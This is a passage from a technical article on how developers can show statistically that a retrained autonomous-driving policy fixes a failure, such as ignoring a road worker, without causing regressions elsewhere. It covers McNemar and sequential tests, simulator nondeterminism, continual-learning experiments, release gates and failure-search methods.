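This rule, which allows five failures, only tests whether the policy has improved on a 20% failure rate. Engineers still need to examine each failure and test the 5% limit separately. That second test takes many more encounters because a true failure rate of 4% is so close to the limit. The candidate would need about 2,700 independent encounters for an 80% chance of showing that its failure rate is below 5%.

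### Repeating a scene and adding new ones

These calculations assume that the runs are independent and come from the situations the developer wants to draw conclusions about. If the developer reruns the original road-worker log 300 times without a failure, the 1% bound applies only to that log.

The same limit applies to the earlier example of 200 generated variants from each of four reserved incidents. Even if the candidate passes all 800, those passes may provide little more evidence than four observations without a failure. In that case, the candidate could still fail in up to 53% of incidents.

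Repeated runs on the same scenes can be misleading because, however many there are, they don't measure how much the average score depends on the choice of scenes. *SUV* (2026) evaluated a planner on the NAVSIM benchmark six times with the same weights and random seed, and got 90.84 out of 100 every time. But the scores of the 12,146 individual scenes had a standard deviation of 17.84 points, so a different sample of the same size would typically shift the average by about 0.16 points.

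For m scenes with r runs each, the variance of the measured failure rate is

B/m + W/(mr),

where B is the variance of the failure rate between scenes and W is the average variance between runs of the same scene. Extra runs reduce only the second term, while extra scenes reduce both. Suppose a policy fails 40% of the time in half of all road-worker scenes and never in the rest, so that B = 0.04 and W = 0.12. The developer can afford 300 runs:

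| Scenes | Runs per scene | Standard error of the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 6.6 percentage points |
| 100 | 3 | 2.8 percentage points |
| 300 | 1 | 2.3 percentage points |

New scenes are better than repeat runs for estimating the overall failure rate. The developer still needs repeat runs to check whether the candidate has fixed a particular case or whether a new failure is real.

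Developers can get more from a few repeats by varying one factor in steps. Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, placed two parked cars in CARLA and narrowed the gap between them from 3.64 metres to nothing in 12 steps. They ran each driving agent three times at each width and fitted the curve

P(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(x − x*))),

where P is the probability that the agent tries to drive through a gap of width x, β is the steepness of the curve, and x* is the width at which the agent tries half the time. Three clean runs at a single width would leave a failure rate of up to 63% possible. But together, the 36 runs placed x* for TFv6, a learned agent, at 2.82 metres, with a 95% interval from 2.59 to 3.06. For the road worker, a developer could vary the distance at which the sign turns to STOP and check whether the update moved the point at which the vehicle starts to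 fail.

This only works if the policy's behaviour changes steadily along the chosen factor. In another test by Bulat and colleagues, a vending machine and two waste bins extended further and further into an otherwise open road. TFv6 did not proceed in some scenes where its lane was clear, but it passed cleanly in every run at the deepest intrusion. A smooth curve would describe this behaviour badly, so testers should look at the individual results before fitting one.

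### A paired comparison on 200 cases

To compare two policies, the developer runs both on the same cases. Suppose the validation set contains 200 road-worker encounters from different incidents, collected regardless of outcome. The deployed policy fails 40 and the candidate fails 8:

| | Candidate passes | Candidate fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed policy passes | 157 | 3 | 160 |
| Deployed policy fails | 35 | 5 | 40 |
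| Total | 192 | 8 | 200 |

The exact McNemar test uses only the 38 cases in which the verdicts differ. If neither policy were better, each of these would be equally likely to be a fail-to-pass case or a pass-to-fail case, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 35 to 3, in either direction, is

p = 2 × [C(38,0) + C(38,1) + C(38,2) + C(38,3)] / 2³⁸ = 2 × 9,178 / 2³⁸ ≈ 0.00000007,

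where C(38,i) is the number of ways to choose i cases out of 38. Chance is therefore a very poor explanation for the improvement.

The evidence for the fix is the small number of new failures compared with the 35 repaired cases. The repairs alone would not be convincing. If both policies failed at random in 20% of runs of every case, the candidate would still pass about 32 of the 40 cases that the deployed policy failed, but it would also fail about 32 cases that the deployed policy passed.

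This is also why a set that contains only the deployed policy's past failures is useless for this test. With 40 such cases, an unchanged policy would pass about 32 and could not produce a new failure, because all 40 already count as failures. The p-value would be about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ even though the update did nothing. The test also needs independent cases. If all 200 cases came from four incidents and the candidate did better in all four, a test that treated each incident as one observation would give p = 0.125.

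The three new failures still need an explanation, however small the p-value. Engineers can start by running both policies again on each of the three cases, leaving out the original runs because the candidate's failures there are the reason for choosing these cases. Twenty new runs of each policy might give these results:

| Case | Deployed policy's failures | Candidate's failures | Likely explanation |
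|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 | The update caused a regression |
| B | 4 of 20 | 5 of 20 | Both policies fail here at times |
| C | 0 of 20 | 2 of 20 | Unclear without more runs |

Case A matters even though the candidate is much better overall. If the case involves a worker at night and the update made the vehicle brake too late under work lamps, the fleet would fail repeatedly at night worksites. Like the overall failure rate, the McNemar test does not account for how severe each failure is.

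### Where the variation comes from

Some policies behave randomly by design. A diffusion planner, for example, turns random noise into a path, so it may plan a different path each time for the same scene. Bulat and colleagues could isolate this kind of variation in their tests of a warehouse robot because their simulator, Isaac Sim, was deterministic, so any difference between runs came from the robot's policy.

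CARLA does not reproduce runs exactly. When Bulat and colleagues ran the same scenario five times with the same random seed, they got two outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. The runs matched until a collision, when the physics calculations diverged.

In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin measured the problem on a larger scale. They ran the learned driving system TransFuser++ ten times on each of the 220 Bench2Drive scenarios in CARLA, and 96 scenarios (43.6%) gave different results across runs. In one of the least stable scenarios, another car cut in ahead of the self-driving car in some runs and caused a severe crash, but stayed slightly behind in others and caused a milder one. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator tested with a different driving agent, results varied in only 3 of 1,000 scenarios.

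The 43.6% figure probably overstates how often a pass turns into a fail, because it includes scenarios in which only the number of violations changed. Most of the variation was in collisions with other vehicles and in driving too slowly, and a known fault in CARLA's collision detection may have contributed. The number of stop signs the vehicle ran did not vary. A road-worker test that checks only whether the vehicle stops may therefore be more stable than one that also depends on the traffic behind. However, the stop-sign count may have stayed the same because the vehicle had few chances to run one.

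Osikowicz and colleagues found that repeated runs in CARLA almost always started to differ within the first three observations, which suggests that the main cause is how the simulator sets up a scenario. They also suspect rounding errors, parallel tasks finishing in a different order, and code that relies on the computer's clock. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) had already linked variation in CARLA to collisions and to the load on the computer. The driving software can contribute too. *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) got varying results from 30 identical simulations, partly because its motion controller did not calculate commands in a repeatable way.

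Small variations in a graphics processor's calculations can change whether a driving policy passes a scenario. In *VLG-Drive* (2026), these variations shifted the first planned path by a few centimetres from run to run, and the closed loop amplified the difference. The score of a single scenario varied with a standard deviation of 12 points, or 16 points when the processor model changed. The average over all repeated scenarios moved by only 0.4 and 1.4 points respectively, with no clear sign of a real shift. A stable average is useful for comparing planners, but a developer checking whether one particular failure is gone has to account for the much larger variation in single scenarios.

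Removing unstable tests from a failure-enriched set would be a mistake, because a policy that ignores the road worker in 20% of runs produces this kind of test. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) excluded its unstable tests, which made up 1% to 5% of the total. Amini and colleagues watched recordings of 40 unstable tests and found physically impossible events, such as a street disappearing under the vehicle, in only one. In the others, the variation might point to a real weakness in the driving system.

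Osikowicz and colleagues recommend running at least 30 scenarios ten times each to check how unstable a test setup is. At five minutes per run, this takes about 25 hours. Ten runs are enough to find badly unstable scenarios, but not rare failures. A policy that fails a scenario 5% of the time will pass all ten runs 60% of the time.

Training also adds variation, because it usually involves random choices such as the order of the examples. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) trained driving policies in MetaDrive several times with the same settings but different random seeds. On the hardest level, the share of test episodes that ended in what the study calls a catastrophe ranged from 0% to 48% across seeds, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points. Each rate came from 50 episodes, and chance variation in independent episodes would explain a standard deviation of at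 most about 7 points.

Other systems vary less between training runs. Three runs of the planner *CLOVER* (2026) differed by less than 0.02 points on NAVSIM, although that score is an average over thousands of scenes and can hide differences in individual ones. In tests on a robot arm, *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) found no clear difference between seeds for one type of policy, but for another type the seed affected whether the arm started moving.

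A developer releases one set of weights, so the evidence for a fix should come from testing those weights. If the developer retrains the policy after the test, even with the same data and settings, the new version may not stop for the road worker as reliably, and it needs its own test.

### Testing many scenario types at once

A developer usually tests the update on many types of scenario. Suppose the developer tests 20 types, each at the 5% significance level, and the update affects none of them. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one shows a significant difference is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

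The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.25% for each of the 20. To rule out an unchanged failure rate of 20% at this level, the developer needs 27 clean runs instead of 14. Holm's correction gives the same protection and misses fewer real differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026), a study of how camera-based driving models perform in unfamiliar conditions, used Holm's correction with paired tests on matched episodes.

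The correction matters most when the developer wants to claim an improvement in whichever types showed one. It isn't necessary if the release gate requires the candidate to pass a separate test for every type, because a policy with an unchanged failure rate in one type still has at most a 5% chance of passing that type's test. When the developer is looking for regressions, a strict correction makes real ones easier to miss. The developer could instead do new runs after every warning from the uncorrected tests, and judge the regression on the new results.

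### Stopping early

Stopping a test as soon as the results look good also produces false confidence. Suppose a team wants 14 clean runs in a row and restarts the count after each failure, perhaps because it blames the simulator. A policy that still fails 20% of the time will reach 14 in a row after about 109 runs on average, so the team will eventually approve it if it keeps testing.

The team can stop early without this problem if it uses a sequential test, which sets the stopping rule in advance. The sequential probability ratio test divides the probability of the results if the policy is fixed by their probability if it is unchanged. This ratio starts at 1. If a fixed policy fails 4% of the time and an unchanged one fails 20%, each pass multiplies the ratio by 0.96/0.80 = 1.2, and each failure multiplies it by 0.04/0.20 = 0.2. The team accepts the fix if the ratio reaches 20 and rejects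 it if the ratio falls to 0.1. An unchanged policy then has at most a 5% chance of acceptance, and a fixed one has at most a 10% chance of rejection.

Under these rules, 17 clean runs are enough to confirm the fix. If one run fails, the team needs 27 runs in total. A second failure within the first seven runs ends the test.

In practice the team knows neither policy's true failure rate. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) presents STEP, a sequential test for this situation that compares a new robot policy with a baseline and uses fewer trials when the difference between them is large. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential comparison to measures with more than two outcomes. In the road worker case, the measure could be the distance at which the vehicle stops. *AgentAssay* (2026) applies the probability ratio test to regression testing of AI agents, whose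 behaviour also varies between runs. These methods were developed outside driving, but the mathematics also applies to driving if the trials are independent. They should be most useful on a test track, where each run takes people and time.

### Finding no change and showing that there is none

A test that finds no significant difference does not show that two policies are equally good. *MOVER* (2026) compared versions of a planner at three points in time in each of 5,119 driving situations, and counted 29 collisions for one version and 18 for another. The second count is 38% lower, but the p-value is 0.14 even assuming the collisions are independent. The counts are compatible with anything from a drop of about two thirds to a rise of about 15%.

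The same problem affects checks for regressions. Even with perfectly reliable verdicts, a panel of 56 scenarios has a 57% chance of missing a regression that affects 1% of all scenarios.

To show that an update has not made ordinary driving worse, the developer has to decide before the test how large an increase in failures it would accept, then collect enough data to rule out a larger one. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test.

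In the earlier failure-enriched set, the deployed and candidate policies each failed 2 of 2,000 ordinary cases, but the 95% upper bound on the candidate's failure rate is 0.31%. At that rate, the candidate would have about 3,100 ordinary failures per million trips on the road, compared with 1,000 for the deployed policy. The road-worker fix prevents 16 failures per million trips, so the test cannot rule out an increase in ordinary failures more than 100 times as large as the benefit.

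The developer would need about 48 million ordinary runs of each policy, on separate samples, to have an 80% chance of ruling out an increase of 16 ordinary failures per million trips. Running both policies on the same scenes reduces this number, because only disagreements between them add uncertainty. If the policies disagreed in 1 of every 10,000 ordinary scenes, about 2.4 million scenes would be enough. The developer can therefore confirm the road-worker improvement with a few dozen to a few hundred independent cases, but would need millions to show that new failures elsewhere don't cancel it out.

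## Checking that the update has not broken other driving

Developers would need millions of test runs to rule out even a small rise in failures across all other driving. But they can find many regressions with far fewer runs by comparing the old and updated policies scenario by scenario and focusing on those where a new failure would do the most harm. They can also choose a retraining method that causes fewer regressions.

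### How training on failures damages other driving

Training on road workers changes weights that the policy also uses for its other driving. If the developer trained the deployed policy until its average loss stopped falling, some of the effect on that driving will be harmful. Suppose the average loss was

w_r L_r + w_o L_o,

where L_r and L_o are the losses on road-worker and ordinary scenes, and w_r and w_o are their shares of the training data. At the point where small steps no longer reduce the average, the weighted gradients cancel out:

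w_r ∇L_r = −w_o ∇L_o.

Unless both gradients are zero, they point in opposite directions, and a small step that improves one type of scene makes the other worse. If there are 10,000 ordinary scenes for every road-worker scene, each ordinary scene gets worse by only a ten-thousandth of what each road-worker scene gains, but together they cancel the gain, so the average does not improve. In practice, training usually stops before this point, and new recordings can improve all of a policy's driving. The developer may also accept a slightly worse average, because ignoring a road worker is more dangerous than most other mistakes.

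Retraining on failures also changes the mix of training scenes. Suppose the developer retrains on 2,000 road-worker scenes and 8,000 ordinary ones. The share of road-worker scenes rises from 0.01% to 20%, and since most of them end in a stop, the policy may learn to stop too readily. A situation that occurs once in 10,000 ordinary scenes has a 45% chance of being absent from the 8,000. If it is absent and the policy's response to it gets worse during retraining, nothing in the data corrects the problem. Researchers call this loss of earlier learning "forgetting".

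A single batch of training data can cause most of the forgetting. In *ContinualDrive*, most of Diffusion Planner's forgetting came from a group of scenes labelled "stationary in traffic". Training small added modules on this group increased the average distance between the planner's paths and the human drivers' paths by 8 to 10 metres on the other six groups, whether the group came first, fourth or last. With only 10,000 scenes per group, the increase was still 3.9 metres, about seven times the largest increase from any other group. It is unclear what in the data caused this, because only 4% of the group's training scenes matched its label.

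### Counting new failures case by case

If a candidate turns a passes into failures and b failures into passes on a set of n scenarios, its pass rate changes by

(b − a)/n.

The change in pass rate depends only on the difference between the number of fixes and the number of new failures. If both policies pass 950 of 1,000 scenarios, the candidate may have no new failures, or it may have 50 new failures and 50 fixes.

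Li, Mao and colleagues found that new failures and new passes almost exactly cancelled out in PlanTF. They tested the planner on scenarios from each group just after it had trained on that group, and again at the end of the run. Over 576 comparisons, 116 passes became failures and 117 failures became passes, so the pass rate hardly moved even though 40% of the results changed. Individual rounds of training had a similar effect. In one run of each method, a round changed an average of 26–29% of PlanTF's results on the groups it did not cover, while the pass rate on those groups fell by at most 6 percentage points.

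Ordinary training reduces errors over all samples together. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) points out that this objective does not constrain the result on any particular sample, so a new model can be more accurate overall and still get some samples wrong that the old model got right.

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, introduced the name "negative flips" for such cases in image classification, along with a training method to reduce them. Ordinary distillation trains a new model to copy an old one, including its mistakes. Their method, Focal Distillation, gives more weight to the samples that the old model classified correctly. In general form, such a loss is

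L = L_task + Σ c_i D(new(x_i), old(x_i)),

where L_task is the normal training loss, D measures how far the two models' outputs differ on sample x_i, and c_i is larger if the old model was right. Yan and colleagues also report that using an ensemble of several networks as the old model reduced negative flips further without affecting the new model's accuracy. Work on the problem has continued since, for example in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025).

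A driving developer could use the same idea by training the candidate to copy the deployed policy's plans in scenes it passes and to depart from them in the road-worker scenes it fails. But a driving scene can have several good plans, unlike an image with one correct label, so this training might also preserve habits that have nothing to do with safety. ContinualDrive did not test such a method.

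### Twenty-four updates compared with the deployed policy

Li, Mao and colleagues built ContinualDrive to find out whether an updated planner is better than the deployed one, and which scenarios it fails that the deployed one passed. The seven groups of nuPlan logs together held 413,939 training samples. Their labels were going straight at traffic lights, following another vehicle, high sideways acceleration, driving near several vehicles, waiting for pedestrians, pick-up and drop-off areas, and standing in traffic. The labels are loose; for example, all the training scenes in the pick-up group came from car parks.

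The researchers updated each of the two planners on one group after another, using four methods:

- retraining the whole network;
- training only small added modules;
- training the modules with replay of stored scenes from earlier groups;
- training the modules with gradient projection, which tries to block changes that would affect earlier groups.

They ran each combination three times, twice in the same order with different random seeds and once in reverse order, for a total of 24 core runs. Each final version then drove 56 simulated 20-second scenarios, eight from each group. It drove each scenario once with replayed traffic and once among rule-based vehicles that reacted to it.

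None of the 24 updates measurably improved on the deployed planner in closed loop. With two measures and two kinds of traffic, there were 96 comparisons. No 95% interval lay entirely above zero, and 38 lay entirely below. The case-by-case counts, summed over each planner's 12 runs, were:

| Planner | Traffic | Pass-to-fail | Fail-to-pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF | Replayed | 146 | 56 |
| PlanTF | Rule-based | 130 | 65 |
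| Diffusion Planner | Replayed | 107 | 23 |
| Diffusion Planner | Rule-based | 121 | 32 |

The number of possible flips in each direction depends on how many scenarios the deployed planner passed. PlanTF's deployed version passed 32 of the 56 scenarios with replayed traffic, so its 12 runs could lose 384 passes and repair 288 failures. They lost 38% of the passes and repaired 19% of the failures. Diffusion Planner's deployed version passed 48, so its runs could lose 576 passes and repair only 96 failures. They lost 19% of the passes and repaired 24% of the failures. PlanTF's lack of improvement is more informative because it had plenty of room to improve.

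All 12 PlanTF runs got worse in closed loop, but the six in which open-loop error fell would have passed a release gate based on that error. Six runs would also have passed a second gate, which applied a similar measure to the simulated scenarios. Seven different runs would have passed at least one of the gates, and three of those seven had a statistically detectable loss in closed loop. In replayed traffic, across the six runs that passed the first gate, 57 cases changed from pass to fail and 30 changed from fail to pass.

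Open-loop tests detected severe damage. In the four runs where Diffusion Planner's driving collapsed, its average path error rose from 3 metres to between 8 and 11 metres. Li, Mao and colleagues therefore recommend using open-loop tests to detect collapse and closed-loop tests to decide whether an update is better.

### How small a loss the experiment could detect

The 56 scenarios were enough to detect only large changes. With eight scenarios per group, a paired test had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 0.17 for PlanTF or 0.14 for Diffusion Planner on the 0-to-1 driving score. Detecting a change of 0.05 would take about 90 scenarios per group for PlanTF and 63 for Diffusion Planner.

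The researchers later tested the final versions from one run of each method on a larger panel of 630 scenarios from the same seven groups. All eight versions scored below their deployed planner. With replay, Diffusion Planner had gained 0.005 on the small panel but lost 0.031 on the large one, where it passed 547 scenarios and the deployed version passed 558. With gradient projection, it passed 555. The results have no confidence intervals, and a difference of three scenarios could easily be chance, but they don't support the slight gains on the small panel.

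Training seeds were another source of changed verdicts. The table compares the number of verdicts that differed between the deployed planner and its update with the number that differed between two updates trained with different seeds. All figures are out of 56 scenarios in replayed traffic:

| Method | PlanTF: update vs deployed | PlanTF: seed vs seed | Diffusion Planner: update vs deployed | Diffusion Planner: seed vs seed |
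|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 23 | 4 | 17 | 8 |
| Small modules | 16 | 8 | 30 | 5 |
| Modules with replay | 14 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Modules with gradient projection | 12 | 13 | 4 | 5 |

In 2,048 repeated evaluations of the deployed planners, every result was reproduced exactly, so the simulator did not cause these differences. When PlanTF was trained with gradient projection, changing the seed altered as many verdicts as the whole update did. Which scenarios flipped in one run is therefore weak evidence for comparing training methods. But a flip that depends on the seed is still a real failure of the weights that the developer plans to release, and retraining with another seed may replace it with a different failure.

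### A group kept out of the updates

Li, Mao and colleagues used an eighth group, high-speed driving, only for evaluation, and call it a sentinel. An update can improve the planner on the groups it includes while damaging driving it doesn't cover, and scores on the seven trained groups cannot show this damage. For the road-worker fix, a sentinel could be roundabouts or level crossings, as long as the developer leaves them out of the retraining data.

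The deployed version of Diffusion Planner passed all eight sentinel scenarios in replayed traffic. In one run of each method, it passed three after the whole network was retrained and one after only the small modules were trained. It still passed all eight with replay or gradient projection, but replay increased its average path error on a larger set of high-speed scenes from 4.7 to 7.9 metres. On the seven trained groups, the error rose by less than a metre.

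PlanTF's results with replay depended on the order of the groups. The deployed version passed six of the eight sentinel scenarios. With replay, the updated version passed seven and six in the two runs with the normal order, but only two in the reverse order. Eight scenarios are too few for a firm conclusion, but a plausible explanation is that replay used scenes from earlier rounds of updating and none from the deployed planner's original training, which for PlanTF included high-speed driving. A developer who still has the original training data should probably replay some of that too.

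### How far the results apply to a real repair

ContinualDrive simulates updates by regrouping old logs. It uses neither new fleet data nor recordings of the planners' own failures, so it does not measure the side effects of a targeted repair. The planners also receive object positions and a map, so the experiment does not test for regressions in perception. The researchers trained PlanTF's deployed version themselves, and it is much weaker than any planner a company would put on public roads.

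The training recipe may have caused part of the damage to Diffusion Planner. Its published weights are a moving average over many training steps, which smooths out fluctuations. The researchers did not average the weights they updated and tested, and did not check whether averaging would have prevented the collapse. In a separate test on the first group, a lower learning rate delayed the rise in path error but didn't prevent it. The recipe is unlikely to explain all of the damage, because the same settings did little damage in most rounds, and replay prevented the collapse unless the damaging group came first.

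A smaller update helped when the small modules were used alone but hurt when replay was added. With 10,000 scenes per group and about a sixth of the training steps, Diffusion Planner scored 0.528 instead of 0.318 with the modules alone, and 0.723 instead of 0.828 with replay.

### What the remedies achieved

The next table compares the methods in the same order of groups and with the same seed. It adds joint retraining, in which the planner starts from the deployed weights and trains on all seven groups mixed together. All results are from the 56 scenarios in replayed traffic:

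| Method | PlanTF score | PlanTF passes | Diffusion Planner score | Diffusion Planner passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed version | 0.528 | 32 | 0.823 | 48 |
| Whole network, group by group | 0.258 | 17 | 0.538 | 37 |
| Small modules, group by group | 0.378 | 24 | 0.318 | 22 |
| Small modules with replay | 0.454 | 28 | 0.828 | 49 |
| Small modules with gradient projection | 0.406 | 26 | 0.832 | 50 |
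| Whole network, joint retraining | 0.480 | 28 | 0.742 | 45 |
| Small modules, joint retraining | 0.459 | 28 | 0.822 | 48 |

Training only small modules did not reliably protect other driving. It did less damage than retraining the whole network in PlanTF, but more in Diffusion Planner. LoRA, another type of small module, adds trainable low-rank matrices to existing layers. It left Diffusion Planner at 0.527 without replay when the groups were in the order used for the table. In two other orders, both planners ended within 0.03 of their deployed versions.

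Replay used 512 stored scenes from each completed group, which increased the number of scenes processed by 19%. It removed almost all of the damage from the stationary group when that group came last. When that group came first, replay had no stored scenes to use, so it gave no protection. Diffusion Planner's average path error then rose to 11 metres, and later rounds reversed most of the increase. A developer who tested only the final version would not know that an intermediate version was dangerous.

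Gradient projection works on the inputs to each layer. If a layer multiplies its input h by a matrix W, a change ΔW leaves the output for h the same whenever ΔW h = 0. The method finds the main directions U of the inputs from earlier groups and replaces the gradient G with

G(I − UUᵀ),

which removes the part that would change the response to those inputs. In ContinualDrive the protection leaked, because the training algorithm rescales the step for each weight separately after the projection. In one traced run, about 10% of the change to one of the matrices in each module still fell in the protected directions. The method also gave less consistent results than replay. With a second seed, Diffusion Planner scored 0.745 instead of 0.832.

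A method can limit regressions just by limiting how much the policy changes. The researchers compared two protective methods, replay and gradient projection, with stopping the training of the unprotected modules immediately before the damaging group. They found no detectable difference in Diffusion Planner's closed-loop score. The planner learned little from that group under either method, since its path error there improved by at most 2 centimetres. A similar result for the road-worker fix would mean few new failures, but the original failure would remain. A developer should therefore check both whether a protective method allows the repair and whether it prevents regressions.

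Joint retraining avoids the problem of order, and it recovered roughly half to nearly all of the driving score that the matching group-by-group method had lost. But none of the four jointly trained planners scored higher than its deployed version. Depending on the planner and the traffic, the jointly trained version failed 1 to 11 scenarios that the deployed version passed, and passed 2 to 7 that the deployed version failed. Joint retraining would probably be the best starting point for the road-worker fix, including the original training data where possible, though it takes more computation than a small update.

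### A release gate for the road-worker fix

A release gate sets the rules for approving a candidate before anyone sees its results. These thresholds are invented:

| Requirement | Rule |
|---|---|
| Gain on the failure | In 200 independent road-worker encounters, the candidate fails significantly less often than the deployed policy, and the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is below 10% |
| Loss in other rare situations | In each of 20 rare strata, including some that the retraining data left out, at most 12 confirmed new failures in 2,000 scenarios |
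| Severe new failures | Engineers review every pass-to-fail case that could injure someone, and any that recurs blocks the release |
| Needless braking | Hard braking without a hazard rises by no more than 10% |

The candidate from the previous section meets the first requirement. It failed in 8 of 200 encounters, compared with 40 for the deployed policy. It passes the McNemar test easily, and the upper bound on its failure rate is about 7%.

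The limits for the other strata have to catch harmful updates without rejecting almost every good one. Suppose a harmful update causes new failures in 1% of a stratum's scenarios, while an acceptable one causes them in 0.2% of scenarios in every stratum:

| Scenarios per stratum | New failures allowed | Harmful update passes that stratum | Acceptable update passes one stratum | Acceptable update passes all 20 |
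|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 4.9% | 55% | Almost never |
| 1,000 | 4 | 2.9% | 95% | 34% |
| 2,000 | 12 | 3.9% | Over 99.9% | 99% |

With 300 scenarios per stratum, a rule that allows no new failures is no better at stopping the harmful update than the rule that uses 2,000 scenarios, and it rejects nearly every acceptable update. A team that keeps seeing good updates fail will be tempted to overrule the gate.

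The limit applies only to confirmed new failures, meaning those that recur when engineers rerun both policies. Otherwise, an unchanged policy that fails at random in 5% of runs would show about 95 new failures in 2,000 scenarios, and the gate would reject it.

A 1% threshold is suitable only for rare situations. It corresponds to 1 extra failure per million trips in a stratum that makes up 0.01% of trips, but 500 in one that makes up 5%. The road-worker fix prevents only 16 failures per million trips. Common strata need much stricter limits and far more scenarios, and even then the gate will mainly catch larger regressions.

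Engineers should review each severe new failure individually because the counts ignore severity. They should rerun both policies and check whether the failure also occurs in similar scenes and whether the deployed policy passed only narrowly. If the deployed policy stopped 10 centimetres short of a pedestrian and the candidate hits that pedestrian, both policies may share a weakness.

The limit on braking keeps an overly cautious policy from passing. ContinualDrive's pass criterion requires a progress ratio of only 0.2, so a very slow vehicle could pass. Paired controls can show whether the candidate stops for workers whose signs don't require it to. Ordinary driving also needs a check, because unnecessary hard braking can cause a rear-end collision.

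The gate should compare each candidate with an older fixed version as well as with the deployed policy. If ten updates in a row each add failures in 0.5% of a stratum's scenarios, most or all of them may pass, and the policy's failure rate in that stratum could rise by up to 5 percentage points. A comparison with the version from ten updates ago would reveal the increase.

### Whether a larger gain can justify a new failure

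Suppose the candidate prevents 16 road-worker failures per million trips but brakes too late for cyclists at night, which causes 2 new failures per million. The fleet makes 500,000 trips a week, and a second repair would take four weeks. Over those 2 million trips, keeping the deployed policy would allow about 32 road-worker failures that the candidate would have prevented, while releasing the candidate would cause about 4 new failures with cyclists. If the failures are equally dangerous, releasing the candidate seems clearly better, and refusing would mean accepting more failures only because they already occur under the deployed policy.

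A rule against any new failure would block nearly all retraining, since even two updates with the same method and data gave different verdicts on 1 to 13 of 56 scenarios. Li, Mao and colleagues cite a method by Zhong Cao and colleagues (2023) which requires that new data never degrade a driving policy. That requirement is reasonable for overall performance but too strict for individual scenarios.

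One argument against the trade is that cyclists would face a new danger so that road workers could be safer, and they have not agreed to that. The size of that danger is also uncertain. The developer has tested road-worker encounters thoroughly because it was trying to fix them, but it may have found the cyclist failure in only two or three scenarios. The failure's true frequency could be several times higher than those scenarios suggest, and the same change in the policy may have caused other failures that the validation set does not contain. A company that is allowed to offset new dangers against old ones also has an incentive to overestimate its gains.

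The developer usually has other options besides choosing between these two versions. It could keep the deployed policy and route vehicles away from known roadworks, or release the candidate only for daytime driving, when the cyclist failure doesn't occur. Either restriction would avoid many of the failures while engineers work on a better candidate. This makes it hard to justify releasing a policy with a severe, recurring failure, unless no restriction can reduce the danger and the gain is large even under pessimistic assumptions. Release is much easier to justify when the failures are minor, such as an awkward lane change or a longer wait at a junction.

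## Searching for failures that the set does not contain

The developer in the previous section learned of the failure with cyclists at night only because the validation set happened to include a few such scenes. Without them, the candidate could have passed every test. Public data also has gaps. Song, Hu and colleagues find in *Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Driving* that accident datasets cover common highway and urban conflicts fairly well but underrepresent rural hazards and combinations of difficult conditions.

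Simulating random trips would eventually reveal unknown failures, but it is very slow. If a policy fails with probability P per run, an estimate of P from n runs has a relative standard error of about

1/√(nP).

Estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to within 10% takes 1/(0.1² × 0.00001) = 10 million runs, the figure *SCARCE* (2026) also gives. At one minute per run, they would take one machine 19 years. Developers therefore use methods that deliberately search for failures.

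### Sweeping the conditions around the repaired case

The simplest search varies the conditions of the repaired scenario and runs every combination, as in the road-worker family of 243 scenarios. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* describes a sweep of a controller that looked reliable in its training conditions. Across a wider range of conditions, only 16.9% of 1,152 simulated trials were acceptable. The study also applied its own pass criterion, which required a safe handover after the stunt, so the wider range of conditions may not explain the whole drop.

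The number of tests in a sweep grows quickly with the number of factors. Ten factors with three values each give 59,049 combinations, and a failure can still fall between the chosen values. If the candidate fails only when the sign turns to STOP at 40 to 45 metres, tests at 30, 50 and 70 metres will miss the failure. *Make Full Use of Testing Information* (2025) fills such gaps by training a model on the results of an initial search and using it to predict the risk at every point of a much finer grid. Even with these predictions, the sweep covers only factors that an engineer thought to include.

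### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely way to make a system fail. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describe a version that needs no access to the system's internals:

1. The tester defines a failure and chooses which disturbances the search may control, such as a pedestrian's acceleration or errors in the vehicle's sensors. A model gives the probability p(x | s) of each disturbance x in state s.
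2. At each time step, a learning algorithm chooses a disturbance and the simulator moves everything forward.
3. Each step earns a reward of log p(x | s). A run that ends in failure earns a large bonus, while any other run incurs a penalty that grows with the distance by which the vehicle avoided failure.
4. The algorithm repeats the simulation many times and increasingly favours choices that led to high rewards.

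Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the highest-scoring failure is the most likely one under the model. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied the method to driving and reports that deep reinforcement learning more efficiently found failures that were more likely than those found by a tree search.

Lee and colleagues also developed a differential version that suits policy updates well because it searches directly for pass-to-fail cases. It runs the new and old systems in two copies of the simulator with the same random seed, and rewards runs in which the new system fails while the old one stays far from failure. However, once the two vehicles behave differently, the same seed can produce different disturbances in each copy. The new policy may then fail only because it faced harder conditions, so engineers should rerun both policies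 before calling the result a regression.

### Adversarial scenarios

Adversarial scenario generation also tries to make the policy fail, but it often ignores how likely the scenario is. In an experiment in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023), a neural network controlled the eight vehicles nearest to the test vehicle. Every tenth of a second it chose one of 33 manoeuvres for each vehicle, and it earned a reward only for a crash. In one crash, three vehicles together boxed in the test vehicle.

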